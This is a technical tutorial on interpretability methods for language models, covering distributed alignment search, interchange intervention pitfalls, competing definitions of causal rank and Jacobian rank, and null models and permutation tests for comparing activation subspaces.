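The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores name position and what DAS finds there. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the predicted output without using the network's normal route. Wu and colleagues showed that the split test alone can't show whether this has happened, and that part of the evidence came from training on too little data. Atticus Geiger, one of Wu's coauthors, became an author of the conference version of Makelov's paper, which says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits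 a small dataset.

### Checks on a patched subspace

The small network shows which tests can expose the problem. In the next table, the base input is again 1 and the source is 5.

| Test | h₃ | (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output after patching the direction | 5 | 5 |
| Output after deleting the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Output after patching every coordinate the direction draws on | 5 | 1 |
| Value of h₂ after patching the direction (normally 0) | 0 | 2 |

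Ablation does not help here. Deleting a direction is the same as patching it from an input of 0, so a direction that passes one test also passes the other.

Enlarging the patch does help. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 draws on h₁ and h₂, and setting both to their source values changes the activation to (5, 0, 1) and removes the effect. In GPT-2 the corresponding test is to patch the whole feed-forward layer, which is why the −8% result is so informative. Two real signals in the layer might normally cancel, and the whole-layer patch can't rule that out, but an experimenter who proposes this has to explain why a network would carry both.

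The experimenter can also compare the patched activation with normal ones. A value of 2 for h₂ is a clear warning, since h₂ is always zero on real inputs. In a large network, the experimenter can split the direction into a read part and an unread part, which can't affect the output, and compare how much each varies between the two kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues found that the unread part of their feed-forward direction separated the two name orders much better than the read part did.

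Searching in the residual stream is safer because all the information at a token position has to pass through it. A signal can bypass a feed-forward layer and still leave correlated but unused traces inside. The experimenter can also check which earlier components write to the direction. Only the attention heads already known to carry name position wrote different values to the residual-stream direction for the two name orders. Rerunning the whole search on shuffled data tests whether the search is flexible enough to succeed even when there is no real variable to find.

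### When the subspace holds the answer instead of the truth

A subspace can pass these checks and still be mislabelled. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applied DAS to three instruction-tuned language models as they judged whether sums were correct. The search found a subspace that seemed to represent arithmetic truth, because intervening on it could turn wrong judgements into right ones.

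The experimenters then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on held-out sums. The probe for whether the sum was correct performed at chance, while the probe for the model's upcoming answer was perfect. So the subspace held the model's verdict, right or wrong. Changing a wrong verdict to a right one improves accuracy but doesn't require any information about the sum.

The truth probe was at chance while the other was perfect, so the model's answers on those sums must have been unrelated to the truth. Any correlation between them would have let the truth probe score above chance. The mistake is easy to make with a more accurate model, because truth and verdict then have the same value on nearly every input, and a high IIA doesn't show which one the subspace holds. Only the inputs the model gets wrong can distinguish them.

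The same study found that asking the models to reason step by step corrected their answers by bypassing the subspace. Swapping the subspace was therefore enough to change the answer with one kind of prompt, but the models didn't depend on it when prompted to reason step by step.

### Why DAS uses only rotations

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace, but causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, doesn't require this. In that theory, a simple algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables match interventions on the network's activations. The experimenter uses an alignment map φ to turn each activation into coordinates, some of which stand for the variable, then swaps those coordinates between inputs and applies φ⁻¹ to get an activation back. This procedure works with any invertible φ, not only a rotation.

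Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the claim is empty without the restriction. Under their assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map aligns the two. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The proof also assumes a countable set of inputs and a network large enough to match the algorithm's order of steps.

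Since each activation identifies its input, φ can act as a lookup table and encode whatever value the algorithm would give its variable on that input. After the swap, φ⁻¹ receives a new combination of coordinates and computes the algorithm's output for it. It then returns an activation that makes the network produce that output, so the algorithm's computation happens in the map rather than in the network.

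The experiments suggest that training can find such maps, or something close to them. On hierarchical equality, in a small three-layer network, linear maps lost much of their IIA in the third layer, while nonlinear maps got nearly perfect IIA in all three. Whether the network seems to have finished using the intermediate result by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. On a network with random, untrained weights, a nonlinear map still scored over 80%.

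The language-model results are harder to dismiss. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did.

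These maps also worked on new test inputs, so held-out data didn't always reveal the problem. They failed when the test used names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise, so in practice a test with new names gives more protection than the theorem alone suggests. The maps are also limited in what they can learn. In the equality task, the hypothesis that the network stores the first item stayed at around 50% IIA with every type of map.

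Requiring the map to be linear limits how much of the computation it can do. A rotation has no nonlinear step, so it can't recognise individual inputs or calculate a new answer from the swapped coordinates. If a linear patch has the predicted effect, the later layers must have done the rest of the computation. Comparisons between layers, or between a trained and an untrained network, are therefore more meaningful. Linear results can still be misleading, as with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

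Because its search is linear, DAS will miss variables that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions a clear case of a nonlinearly represented causal variable in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, but says no such case was known in a pretrained large language model. It distinguishes nonlinear representations from features that need several dimensions but are still linear, which DAS can handle if k is large enough. A failed linear search is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent, but restricting the search to linear subspaces looks like a reasonable starting point for language models.

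### One network, several algorithms

Restricting the map still doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed that the same network can align with many different algorithms. This can happen even in a simple case that uses only linear subspaces.

Suppose a layer holds three numbers, h = (i, j, k), and the network outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that it adds i and j first, and another is that it adds j and k first. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (10, 20, 30).

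| Hypothesis | Direction patched | Patched activation | Output | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i + j first | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (14.5, 15.5, 3) | 33 | 10 + 20 + 3 |
| j + k first | (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, 24.5, 25.5) | 51 | 1 + 20 + 30 |

Both hypotheses predict the output of every patch, so both have an IIA of 100%, and held-out data can't distinguish them. The network adds all three numbers in a single step, so it doesn't compute either partial sum first. The patches show that the output depends on i and j only through their sum, and likewise for j and k, but they don't show an order of operations. To support a particular order, an experimenter would have to find a layer that contains one of the partial sums but not its separate terms.

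A high IIA is therefore evidence that an algorithm is compatible with the network's response to the interventions tested. Comparing several candidate algorithms on the same network is more informative than testing only one, particularly with base and source inputs on which their predictions differ.

### DAS in benchmarks

Benchmarks compare DAS with other ways of choosing what to patch. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL in 2024 to test whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. For example, a patch meant to change the country a model assigns to a city should leave the city's language unchanged. This test detects subspaces that change the country only by replacing all of the model's information about the city. The best results on the language model Llama 2 7B came from a version of DAS trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others.

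*MIB* covers four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can locate a hypothesised variable in a layer, and scores the method by whether patching has the effect the hypothesis predicts. DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions without labels, did no better than individual neurons.

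This is good evidence that supervised training finds subspaces that behave as predicted on new inputs. The private test set for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues failed this kind of test. *MIB* also recommends studying a model only on tasks it can do. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 92% on indirect objects but 6% on the simple multiple-choice questions, so there is little point in looking for the variables behind its multiple-choice answers.

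The comparison with sparse autoencoders is somewhat uneven, because DAS trains on labelled pairs to do almost exactly what the benchmark measures, while an autoencoder has no information about the task until someone selects from its features. Its poor score means that its features are a bad set to choose from for these variables, but not that they describe the activations badly. Because the score depends on the output after a patch, a direction that works through a normally dormant route could still do well. A high rank in *MIB* is therefore a reason to try a method first, but the subspace it finds still needs to be checked.

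## Counting the directions a computation uses

An experimenter using DAS has to choose k, the number of directions to patch. Many papers report how many directions a computation needs and call this number its dimension or rank. They determine it in at least four ways, which can give numbers ranging from one to thousands for the same layer.

### Four counts with the same name

- The *variance dimension* is the number of top principal components needed to explain a chosen share of the activation variance.
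- The *erasure count* is the number of directions an experimenter deletes before a new probe can no longer read a variable.
- The *causal rank* is the smallest number of directions that carries a stated share of an intervention's effect. For patching, it is the dimension of the smallest subspace that transfers the effect from source to base.
- The *Jacobian rank* is the effective rank of E[JᵀJ], where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activation.

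The Jacobian J has a row for each output and a column for each coordinate of the activation, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that coordinate. A small change v to the activation changes the output by about Jv, and the squared length of that change, averaged over many inputs, is about vᵀE[JᵀJ]v. Eigenvectors of E[JᵀJ] with large eigenvalues are therefore directions in which a small change to the activation has a large effect on the output. The effective rank of E[JᵀJ] summarizes how many such directions there are.

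In the three-coordinate layer, with variances 100, 4 and 1 and output y = 2h₂ + 5h₃, the Jacobian is (0, 2, 5) for every input. The matrix E[JᵀJ] has rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 10) and (0, 10, 25). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 29, with eigenvector u = (0, 2, 5)/√29.

| Count | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Variance dimension at 98% | 2 | h₁ explains 95.2%, h₁ and h₂ together 99.0% |
| Erasure count for y | 1 or 2 | LEACE deletes one direction, a least-squares version of INLP deletes two |
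| Causal rank | 1 | Patching u transfers the source's output exactly |
| Jacobian rank | 1 | E[JᵀJ] has one nonzero eigenvalue |

The variance dimension depends on the cutoff. It would be one at 95% and three at 99.5%, although the network is the same.

Finding the causal rank requires searching all subspaces. Suppose an experimenter patches only the top principal components. Patching h₁ transfers nothing, and patching h₁ and h₂ together still leaves 61% of the mean squared gap between the patched output and the source's output. The experimenter would therefore need all three directions and report a causal rank of three.

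The causal rank also depends on the outcome measure. If the output is a single number that depends linearly on the activation, y = g·h, then patching along g always transfers the whole effect, so the causal rank is one however complicated the earlier computation was. With m such outputs, it is at most m. The last layers of a language model come close to the single-output case, because the logit difference between two answers is a linear function of the final activation, apart from normalisation. A causal rank of one measured there is mostly a result of comparing only two answers.

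### One spectrum, several ranks

The Jacobian rank also depends on how one summarises the eigenvalues. Divide them by their total, so that they become shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one. Three summaries are common:

- The entropy-based effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).
- The participation ratio is 1/Σ pᵢ².
- The threshold count is the number of shares above a chosen cutoff.

If n shares are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank, the participation ratio and the threshold count all equal n, provided the cutoff is below 1/n. Otherwise they differ. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802, so the effective rank is e^0.802 = 2.23. The participation ratio is 1/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1.85. With a cutoff of 0.05, the threshold count is 3.

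These differences are small because there are only three shares. They become very large when a spectrum has a long tail. Suppose one direction has half of the total and 500 others have 0.001 each:

| Summary | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 and 500 shares of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.85 | 4.0 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.23 | 44.7 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the total | 2 | 401 |
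| Threshold count, cutoff 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| Threshold count, cutoff 0.0005 | 3 | 501 |

All of these numbers are correct. The participation ratio squares the shares, which gives the largest ones the most weight, and it is never greater than the entropy-based rank. A threshold count can be above or below both. Two papers may therefore report ranks of 4 and 501 for the same spectrum.

Rescaling the activations can also change the Jacobian rank without changing the function. For example, if a layer has coordinates a and b and the network outputs 10a and b, the eigenvalues of E[JᵀJ] are 100 and 1, and the entropy-based rank is 1.06. If the layer stores 10a instead of a, and the next weight on that coordinate is 1 instead of 10, the outputs are the same, but both eigenvalues are 1 and the rank is 2.

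The Jacobian J measures the response to a change of fixed length in the activations, so it ignores how far they normally move in each direction. One remedy is to use the eigenvalues of E[JᵀJ]Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, because these eigenvalues stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. In the three-coordinate layer, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 41, the output variance.

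### Measuring causal rank

The definition of causal rank leaves several choices open, and the experimenter should make them before looking at the results. Let E(k) be the average effect, on held-out inputs, of patching the best k-dimensional subspace found in training, and let E_full be the effect of patching the whole activation. With a tolerance τ, the causal rank is

k(τ) = the smallest k for which E(k) ≥ (1 − τ)·E_full.

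In practice this takes four steps:

1. Fix the task, layer, token position, outcome measure and tolerance. For example, the aim might be to transfer 90% of the full patch's effect on the logit difference.
2. Train a separate subspace for each k, from several random starting points, and measure its effect on inputs that played no part in training. Values of k that roughly double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, cover a wide range with few runs.
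3. Plot the effect against k, beside the effect of control subspaces with the same number of directions.
4. Resample the held-out inputs many times, work out k(τ) for each resample, and report the resulting interval.

The random-subspace control matters more as k grows. If the output is linear in the layer's activations, patching a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional layer transfers k/d of the full effect on average. That is negligible for 5 directions out of 4,096, but a random subspace with three quarters of the layer's dimensions transfers about three quarters of the effect.

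The interval matters because a small error in the effect can cause a large error in k when the curve is nearly flat. Suppose the subspaces with 4, 8 and 16 directions transfer 88%, 91% and 92% of the full effect, each with a standard error of 2 points, and the tolerance is 10%. The causal rank is 8. But if the errors are normal and independent, about 16% of repetitions would give a rank of 4, about 58% would give 8 and about 22% would give 16. In the remaining 4%, none of the three subspaces would reach 90%.

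Some papers instead report the k with the highest score, which is harder to interpret. Adding a direction that doesn't affect later layers shouldn't reduce the effect of a patch, so if such directions are available, the best subspace of k + 1 directions should do at least as well as the best one of k. If the score falls at large k, training has usually overfitted or failed to find the best subspace, so the location of the peak depends on the amount of data as well as on the network.

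The definition does not work when the full patch has no effect or the opposite effect, because there is then no effect in the expected direction to take a share of. Makelov and colleagues found an opposite effect in a GPT-2 feed-forward layer. Patching one direction reduced the logit difference but patching the whole layer increased it, so a causal rank of one would have described the layer poorly.

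### Peaks at one to five directions

*The Confidence Manifold* looks for the directions that separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It applies several of these counts to similar activations, and they disagree widely:

| Method | Number of directions |
|---|---|
| RLACE, an erasure method that removes one direction | 1 |
| DAS, k with the best score | 1 to 5 |
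| PLS, k with the best score | 2 to 8 |
| Dimension estimated from distances between neighbouring activations | 8 to 12 |
| INLP | more than 32 |

The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After RLACE removed one direction, the score was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. After 32 rounds of INLP, it was still between 0.58 and 0.75. The erasure count for correctness is therefore one with RLACE and above 32 with INLP.

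The paper argues that steering and erasure can't bound the rank of the causal subspace, and that only DAS can. Steering moved Qwen2-7B's error rate by 9.1 percentage points between the two strongest pushes, compared with 0.8 for a random direction. This shows that one direction affects the model's answers, but not whether others do too. Erasing one direction is enough to make any two-valued variable linearly unreadable, so successful erasure looks the same whether the network uses one direction or eight.

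Erasure can undercount the directions a computation uses. Suppose a layer holds two independent coordinates, s₁ and s₂, each +1 or −1, and the network outputs their product. Erasing s₁ destroys the behaviour by making the output zero on every input, so an experimenter who used only erasure would have no reason to look for a second direction. But patching s₁ alone gives the source's output only when both inputs have the same s₂. No other single direction works for every pair of inputs either, so the causal rank is two.

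The claim that DAS found the rank is harder to accept. These are the scores for each k:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | **0.762** | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | **0.784** | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | **0.944** | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.924 | 0.925 | **0.927** | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
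| Qwen2 7B | 0.909 | 0.905 | **0.916** | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

The curves are nearly flat, and in every model one direction scores within 0.011 of the peak. The DAS results come from a single random seed and have no error bars, but the PLS sweep gives an idea of the noise. At five dimensions, its scores for the same five models had standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.028 across folds, the subsets of questions held out in turn. This may overstate the uncertainty when comparing values of k, because every k uses the same folds and some of the variation cancels. Still, GPT-2 Large's score goes from 0.783 to 0.763, up to 0.779 and down to 0.739 as k increases, which looks more like noise than a change in what the subspace contains.

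The k at which a model's score peaks is weak evidence of how many directions the model uses. The smallest k that scores within 0.01 of the best is 5 for GPT-2 and 1 for the other four models. With a tolerance of 0.015, it is 1 for all five.

Every peak falls at five directions or fewer, which is also not very surprising because four of the seven values of k in the table are that small. If the scores in each row differed only by independent noise, all five models would peak in that range about 6% of the time. Leaving out k = 32, where every model scores below its peak, raises this to 13%.

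The PLS peaks are unstable too. For Qwen2 7B on TruthfulQA, the peak is at 5 dimensions in the main sweep and at 12 under a slightly different protocol in an appendix. On three other datasets, the same model's peaks in the appendix are at 2, 3 and 5 dimensions. The paper acknowledges that the difference on TruthfulQA between 8 dimensions (0.924) and 12 (0.929) is within the noise.

A more basic problem is that the DAS experiment never ran the language model on the activations it changed. It swapped parts of stored activations to flip a classifier's prediction, so it puts a limit only on how many directions the classifier needs. If that classifier is linear, one direction is always enough. Only the steering experiment changed what a model wrote. The distinction matters because a detector built on five PLS dimensions scored 0.957 when Qwen2 7B was given the multiple-choice answers to read,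 but 0.688 on answers the model had generated itself.

An upper limit of five directions therefore looks safe for that classifier, and the data are compatible with a single direction. To measure the causal rank of the model's answers, the experimenters would have to put the patched activations back into the model and finish the run.

### An estimate of 1,990 directions

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) report a number hundreds of times larger. They define causal dimensionality as the entropy-based effective rank of E[JᵀJ], which this section calls the Jacobian rank. They estimate that it is about 1,990 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, or 86% of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions.

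They didn't compute E[JᵀJ], because that would take about 2,300 backward passes through the network for each input. Instead they used sparse autoencoders of seven sizes and scored every feature by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients without running it. The inputs were 200 passages of general text. For the smallest autoencoder, they set a threshold that exactly 2% of the features exceeded, and then counted the features above the same threshold in the larger ones:

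| Features in the autoencoder | Features above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

They then fitted the curve κ(1 − e^(−m/τ)) to the four largest sizes, where m is the number of features and τ here sets how quickly the curve levels off. The estimate of 1,990 is κ, the level the curve approaches as m grows.

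The counts show no sign of levelling off, however. The second-to-last doubling in size raised the count by 56%, and the last raised it by 87%, so the plateau comes from the choice of formula. The bootstrap interval for κ is 545 to 5,130. Its lower end is below the 1,427 features already counted, and its upper end is more than twice the layer's 2,304 dimensions, which is impossible for a rank. Sarkar and Deka call 1,990 an order-of-magnitude figure, but they treat the ratio of 0.86 as more robust because a second curve gave 0.77. Dividing κ by 2,304 leaves the same relative uncertainty, and the interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.23.

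A bigger difficulty is that a count of features is not a rank, because many features can point in similar directions. The count reached 28,801 with a different family of autoencoders, in which more features are active at once as the dictionary grows. Sarkar and Deka reasonably treat those autoencoders as a poor comparison. But when they kept the decoder of the smallest autoencoder and replaced its encoder with a random one, the count rose from 328 to 3,040, also more than 2,304. The language model was the same, so the count depends heavily on the autoencoder used to measure it.

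Their theoretical argument doesn't close this gap. They argue that, under certain assumptions, the feature count approaches the number of eigenvalues of E[JᵀJ] above some threshold, and that this number is a lower bound on the entropy-based rank. But this number can exceed the entropy-based rank. For eigenvalue shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a low threshold gives a count of 3, while the entropy-based rank is 2.23.

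They also report a participation ratio of about 280, about a seventh of 1,990. It is the more stable of the two numbers because it stays roughly constant across autoencoder sizes and needs no threshold or fitted curve. But they calculated it from the scores of individual features, not the eigenvalues of E[JᵀJ], so it describes how concentrated the scores are and isn't a second estimate of the same rank.

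The paper's claim that causal dimensionality doesn't grow with model size has even less support. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B both had 328 features above the threshold, but Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that they set each model's threshold so that 2% of its 16,384 features, or 328, would exceed it. This calibration also explains why the count is 328 at all eight depths they tested. In a less circular check, they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores and found 336 features. This suggests that the two models have similar distributions of scores, but they tested only one autoencoder size for the 9B model, so they had no curve from which to estimate its rank.

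The most direct test used a synthetic problem with a known answer, in which 50 of 500 features in 64 dimensions were causal. Sarkar and Deka trained autoencoders of eight sizes and checked whether the learned directions matched the causal ones at three cosine-similarity cutoffs. The autoencoders recovered none of the 50 in any of the 24 comparisons. Even at the loosest cutoff, 0.3, a random direction in 64 dimensions would match a given causal direction about 0.8% of the time, so several hundred random features should have produced some matches. Either very few features passed the causal threshold or something was wrong with the test. In both cases, the method has yet to recover a known set of causal directions.

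The number of causal features may still grow more slowly than the number of active ones despite these problems, but this depends on the threshold. Between the smallest and largest autoencoders, the number of features that fire grew 15.6-fold, while the number above the threshold, which count as causal, grew 4.35-fold. At a tenth of that threshold, the causal count grew 21.4-fold, faster than the active count. In another sweep, reported in an appendix, the causal count grew 4.0- to 4.7-fold at thresholds down to a quarter of the original. That is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth reported in the main text at 0.3 times the original threshold.

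### All text or one task

Even a perfect measurement of the Jacobian rank on general text wouldn't answer the question that *The Confidence Manifold* asks, because averaging over inputs combines directions that no single input uses together. Suppose a layer supports 2,000 tasks, each using one direction at right angles to all the others. If the tasks are equally common and their directions have equally large effects, E[JᵀJ] over all text has 2,000 equal eigenvalues and an effective rank of 2,000, but the causal rank for any one task is one.

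Sarkar and Deka give a bound with the same meaning. If a layer contains roughly independent circuits, the Jacobian rank is at most the number of circuits times their average rank. A high rank on general text could therefore come from many simple tasks or a few complicated ones.

One of Sarkar and Deka's experiments shows how much the choice of text matters. Earlier research had identified 56 features that help a small Pythia model match verbs to their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka computed attribution scores on sentences written for that task, the top 5% of features included 55 of the 56. When they used general text, the top 5% included only 4% of the 56. Sentences with difficult verb agreement are rare in general text, so averaging over it gives the relevant features little weight.

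The count for general text helps in deciding how far to compress a layer without damaging anything the model does. An experimenter who wants to monitor or edit one behaviour needs the count for that behaviour. The count also depends on how many values the variable can take. A patch that moves between c average activations, one for each value, needs at most c − 1 directions, because the differences between c points span at most c − 1 dimensions. Two classes need one direction, while a thousand possible answers could need hundreds.

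In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, using prompts in which every example pairs two things by the same relation. They then corrupted the prompts so that the examples no longer agreed, which lowered the model's accuracy. In Llama 3 8B, patching activations from the clean prompt into a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Patching all the remaining dimensions restored none, and patching random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

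This shows that about 70 directions are enough for 78.8% of the effect, but not that 70 are needed. They would also fail a tolerance of 10%, since they miss 21.2% of the effect. The remaining dimensions could have moved the logits towards the right answer without restoring any accuracy. Tang and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean the whole circuit is low-dimensional.

The second study used far more directions. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few descriptions with the matching words, then a new description, such as "dried grape", and the model had to supply the word. The test words came from a set of 1,854 everyday objects. In Llama 3.1 70B, they patched a subspace of about 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192. A larger number is expected, since the subspace had to distinguish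 many hundreds of objects rather than a limited set of relations.

### When effects keep growing with k

Xu and colleagues chose 1,180 from a descriptive analysis, which counted the response patterns that the middle and late layers share and involved no intervention. They found these patterns using an extension of CCA to more than two layers. To decide how many to keep, they shuffled the objects separately in each layer 500 times and kept the patterns that were more strongly shared than 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones.

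They then repeated the experiments with 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, and the effects of patching and ablation grew throughout. Patching 2,048 dimensions restored more of the model's performance than patching 1,180. But when they kept only the subspace and deleted everything else, performance was already close to normal at about 1,180 dimensions and improved little after that. The same layer can therefore have a causal rank near 1,180 on one test and no clear limit on another.

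The tolerance matters here too. With 24 examples in the prompt, patching 1,180 dimensions at the best layer recovered 98% of the lost log-probability when the new description was corrupted, 91% when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, and 88% when the words in the examples were corrupted. With a tolerance of 10%, 1,180 dimensions would be enough for the first two cases but not the third.

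Xu and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that the subspaces matched much less well between layers and between prompts at 2,048 dimensions. They suggest that the extra directions depend more on context but may still be relevant to the task. A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that 1,854 objects, with one row of activations each, can't determine 2,048 directions, so some of the added ones must be arbitrary. The number of objects may also have limited the original count.

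When k is large, the chosen subspace must be compared with random subspaces of the same size. In the 70B model, the chosen subspace had 1,180 dimensions, 14% of the layer, and did far better than random ones. Even deleting 2,048 random dimensions, a quarter of the layer, did little harm. In Qwen2.5 3B, the same procedure selected about 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions (75%), and random subspaces often did as well or better. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, three quarters of the squared length of any direction, so the chosen one has little room to do better.

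The three-coordinate layer shows that a variance cutoff would not have settled how many dimensions to use either. Trained networks can show a similar mismatch between variance and causal effect. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) found that ranking directions by variance gave a different order from ranking them by causal effect in one model family, but the same order in another.

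## Testing a subspace result against chance

A subspace fitted to activations differs from a random one in ways unrelated to the variable of interest. It often holds more variance, it partly fits noise in the sample, and it may have been selected as the best of many candidates. Any of these properties can make an effect or an overlap look impressive. To rule one out as the explanation, an experimenter needs a null model that has the same property but lacks the claimed relation.

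### Matching the null model to the claim

| Null model | What it generates | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random subspaces | Subspaces of equal dimension, with every orientation equally likely | The result isn't due only to the number of directions |
| Variance-matched directions | Random directions holding about as much activation variance as the tested one | An ablation's effect isn't due only to the variance it removes |
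| Covariance-drawn directions | Random directions that tend to point where activations vary most | Two directions are closer than shared variance explains |
| Shuffled labels | Subspaces from the same fitting method after permuting the labels | The fit found a relation to the variable |
| Shuffled pairing | Similarity scores after matching one network's inputs with the wrong inputs in the other | Two networks respond alike to the same inputs |
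| Repeated search | Results of the whole procedure on shuffled data or an untrained network | The search finds more than it would without the variable, or without training |

The first three differ in how the experimenter draws the directions. For a uniform subspace, one fills a d × k matrix with independent normal random numbers and orthonormalises the columns. For covariance-drawn directions, one multiplies that matrix by Σ^{1/2}, the square root of the activation covariance, before orthonormalising. For a variance match, one draws many candidate directions u and keeps those whose variance uᵀΣu is close to that of the tested direction.

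Matching the variance of the random control matters most for ablation. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a uniform random direction holds 1/4,096 of the activation variance on average, or 0.024%. The truth directions in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* held 7.5% on average. In a layer of this size, deleting such a direction would remove about 300 times as much variance as deleting a random one. If later layers rescale the activation, removing that much variance can change the output even when those layers don't use the direction itself.

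### How much random subspaces overlap

Suppose two 16-dimensional subspaces of this layer have an overlap of 0.01. We can compare that number with the overlap expected by chance when one subspace is fixed and the other is drawn uniformly at random. The squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square has an expected value of 1/d. The expected share of the vector's squared length inside a fixed k-dimensional subspace is therefore k/d. The overlap averages this share over the k basis vectors of the random subspace, so its expected value is also k/d, which here is 16/4,096 = 0.0039.

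For random subspaces, the entries of UᵀV are approximately independent and normal with variance 1/d, so the overlap has a standard deviation of about √2/d, or 0.00035. An overlap of 0.01 is therefore about 18 standard deviations above chance, even though on average 99% of the squared length of a vector in either subspace lies outside the other.

The largest principal cosine needs its own chance level because it is the cosine for the best-aligned pair of directions. For large k, this level is about 2√(k/d), which is 0.125 here, or an angle of about 83°. With k at only 16, the level is slightly lower. The chance level for the root mean square of all 16 cosines is about half as large, at 0.0625.

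Chance overlap is much higher in small spaces. Two random planes in three dimensions have an expected overlap of 2/3. The two planes in the earlier example shared an entire direction, but their overlap of 0.56 was still below that average.

### When shared variance looks like a shared concept

Directions fitted to activations are rarely uniform, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. For two directions drawn independently from the activation covariance, the expected squared cosine is about

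tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is 1 divided by the participation ratio of the activation variances. The formula is exact if a few directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, and approximate otherwise.

With a participation ratio of 20, the expected squared cosine is about 0.05, which is about 200 times the uniform value of 1/4,096. A typical cosine is then √0.05 = 0.22. Under the uniform null, cosines have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016, so 0.22 is 14 standard deviations from zero. An experimenter who used that null would conclude that the directions were almost certainly related.

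Random labels can produce this result. Suppose an experimenter splits a set of inputs into two halves at random, takes the difference between the halves' mean activations, and repeats this with a second random split of the same inputs. Each difference is a sum of activations with random weights, so it behaves like a direction drawn from the activation covariance. The two directions will have an expected squared cosine of about 0.05, and comparing them against the uniform null will make two meaningless labels look like related concepts.

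The effect can be even larger for whole subspaces. If 20 directions share all the variance equally, two 16-dimensional subspaces drawn from the covariance have an expected overlap of 16/20 = 0.8, compared with 0.0039 under the uniform null.

The covariance null has the opposite weakness. Even if a network uses the same high-variance directions for two tasks, the two subspaces may overlap no more than expected under this null. A result within the null's range therefore doesn't show that the tasks use separate directions. Interventions on both tasks would be needed to determine whether they do.

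The right null also depends on the extraction method. When labels are shuffled, the vector c of covariances between activations and label has a covariance proportional to Σ, the covariance of the activations. A least-squares probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹c, so the covariance of its weights is proportional to Σ⁻¹, and the probe tends to point where activations vary least. Random directions drawn with covariance Σ are therefore a suitable null for the difference of class means but not for an unpenalised probe. Refitting the same method to shuffled labels reproduces any bias the method has, so the experimenter doesn't need to derive it.

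### Permutation p-values

A permutation test repeats an analysis on shuffled data many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in b of N repetitions, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator of p count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. If there is no relation, the real result is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 results, where N is the number of shuffles, so p is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.002 for 500 shuffles.

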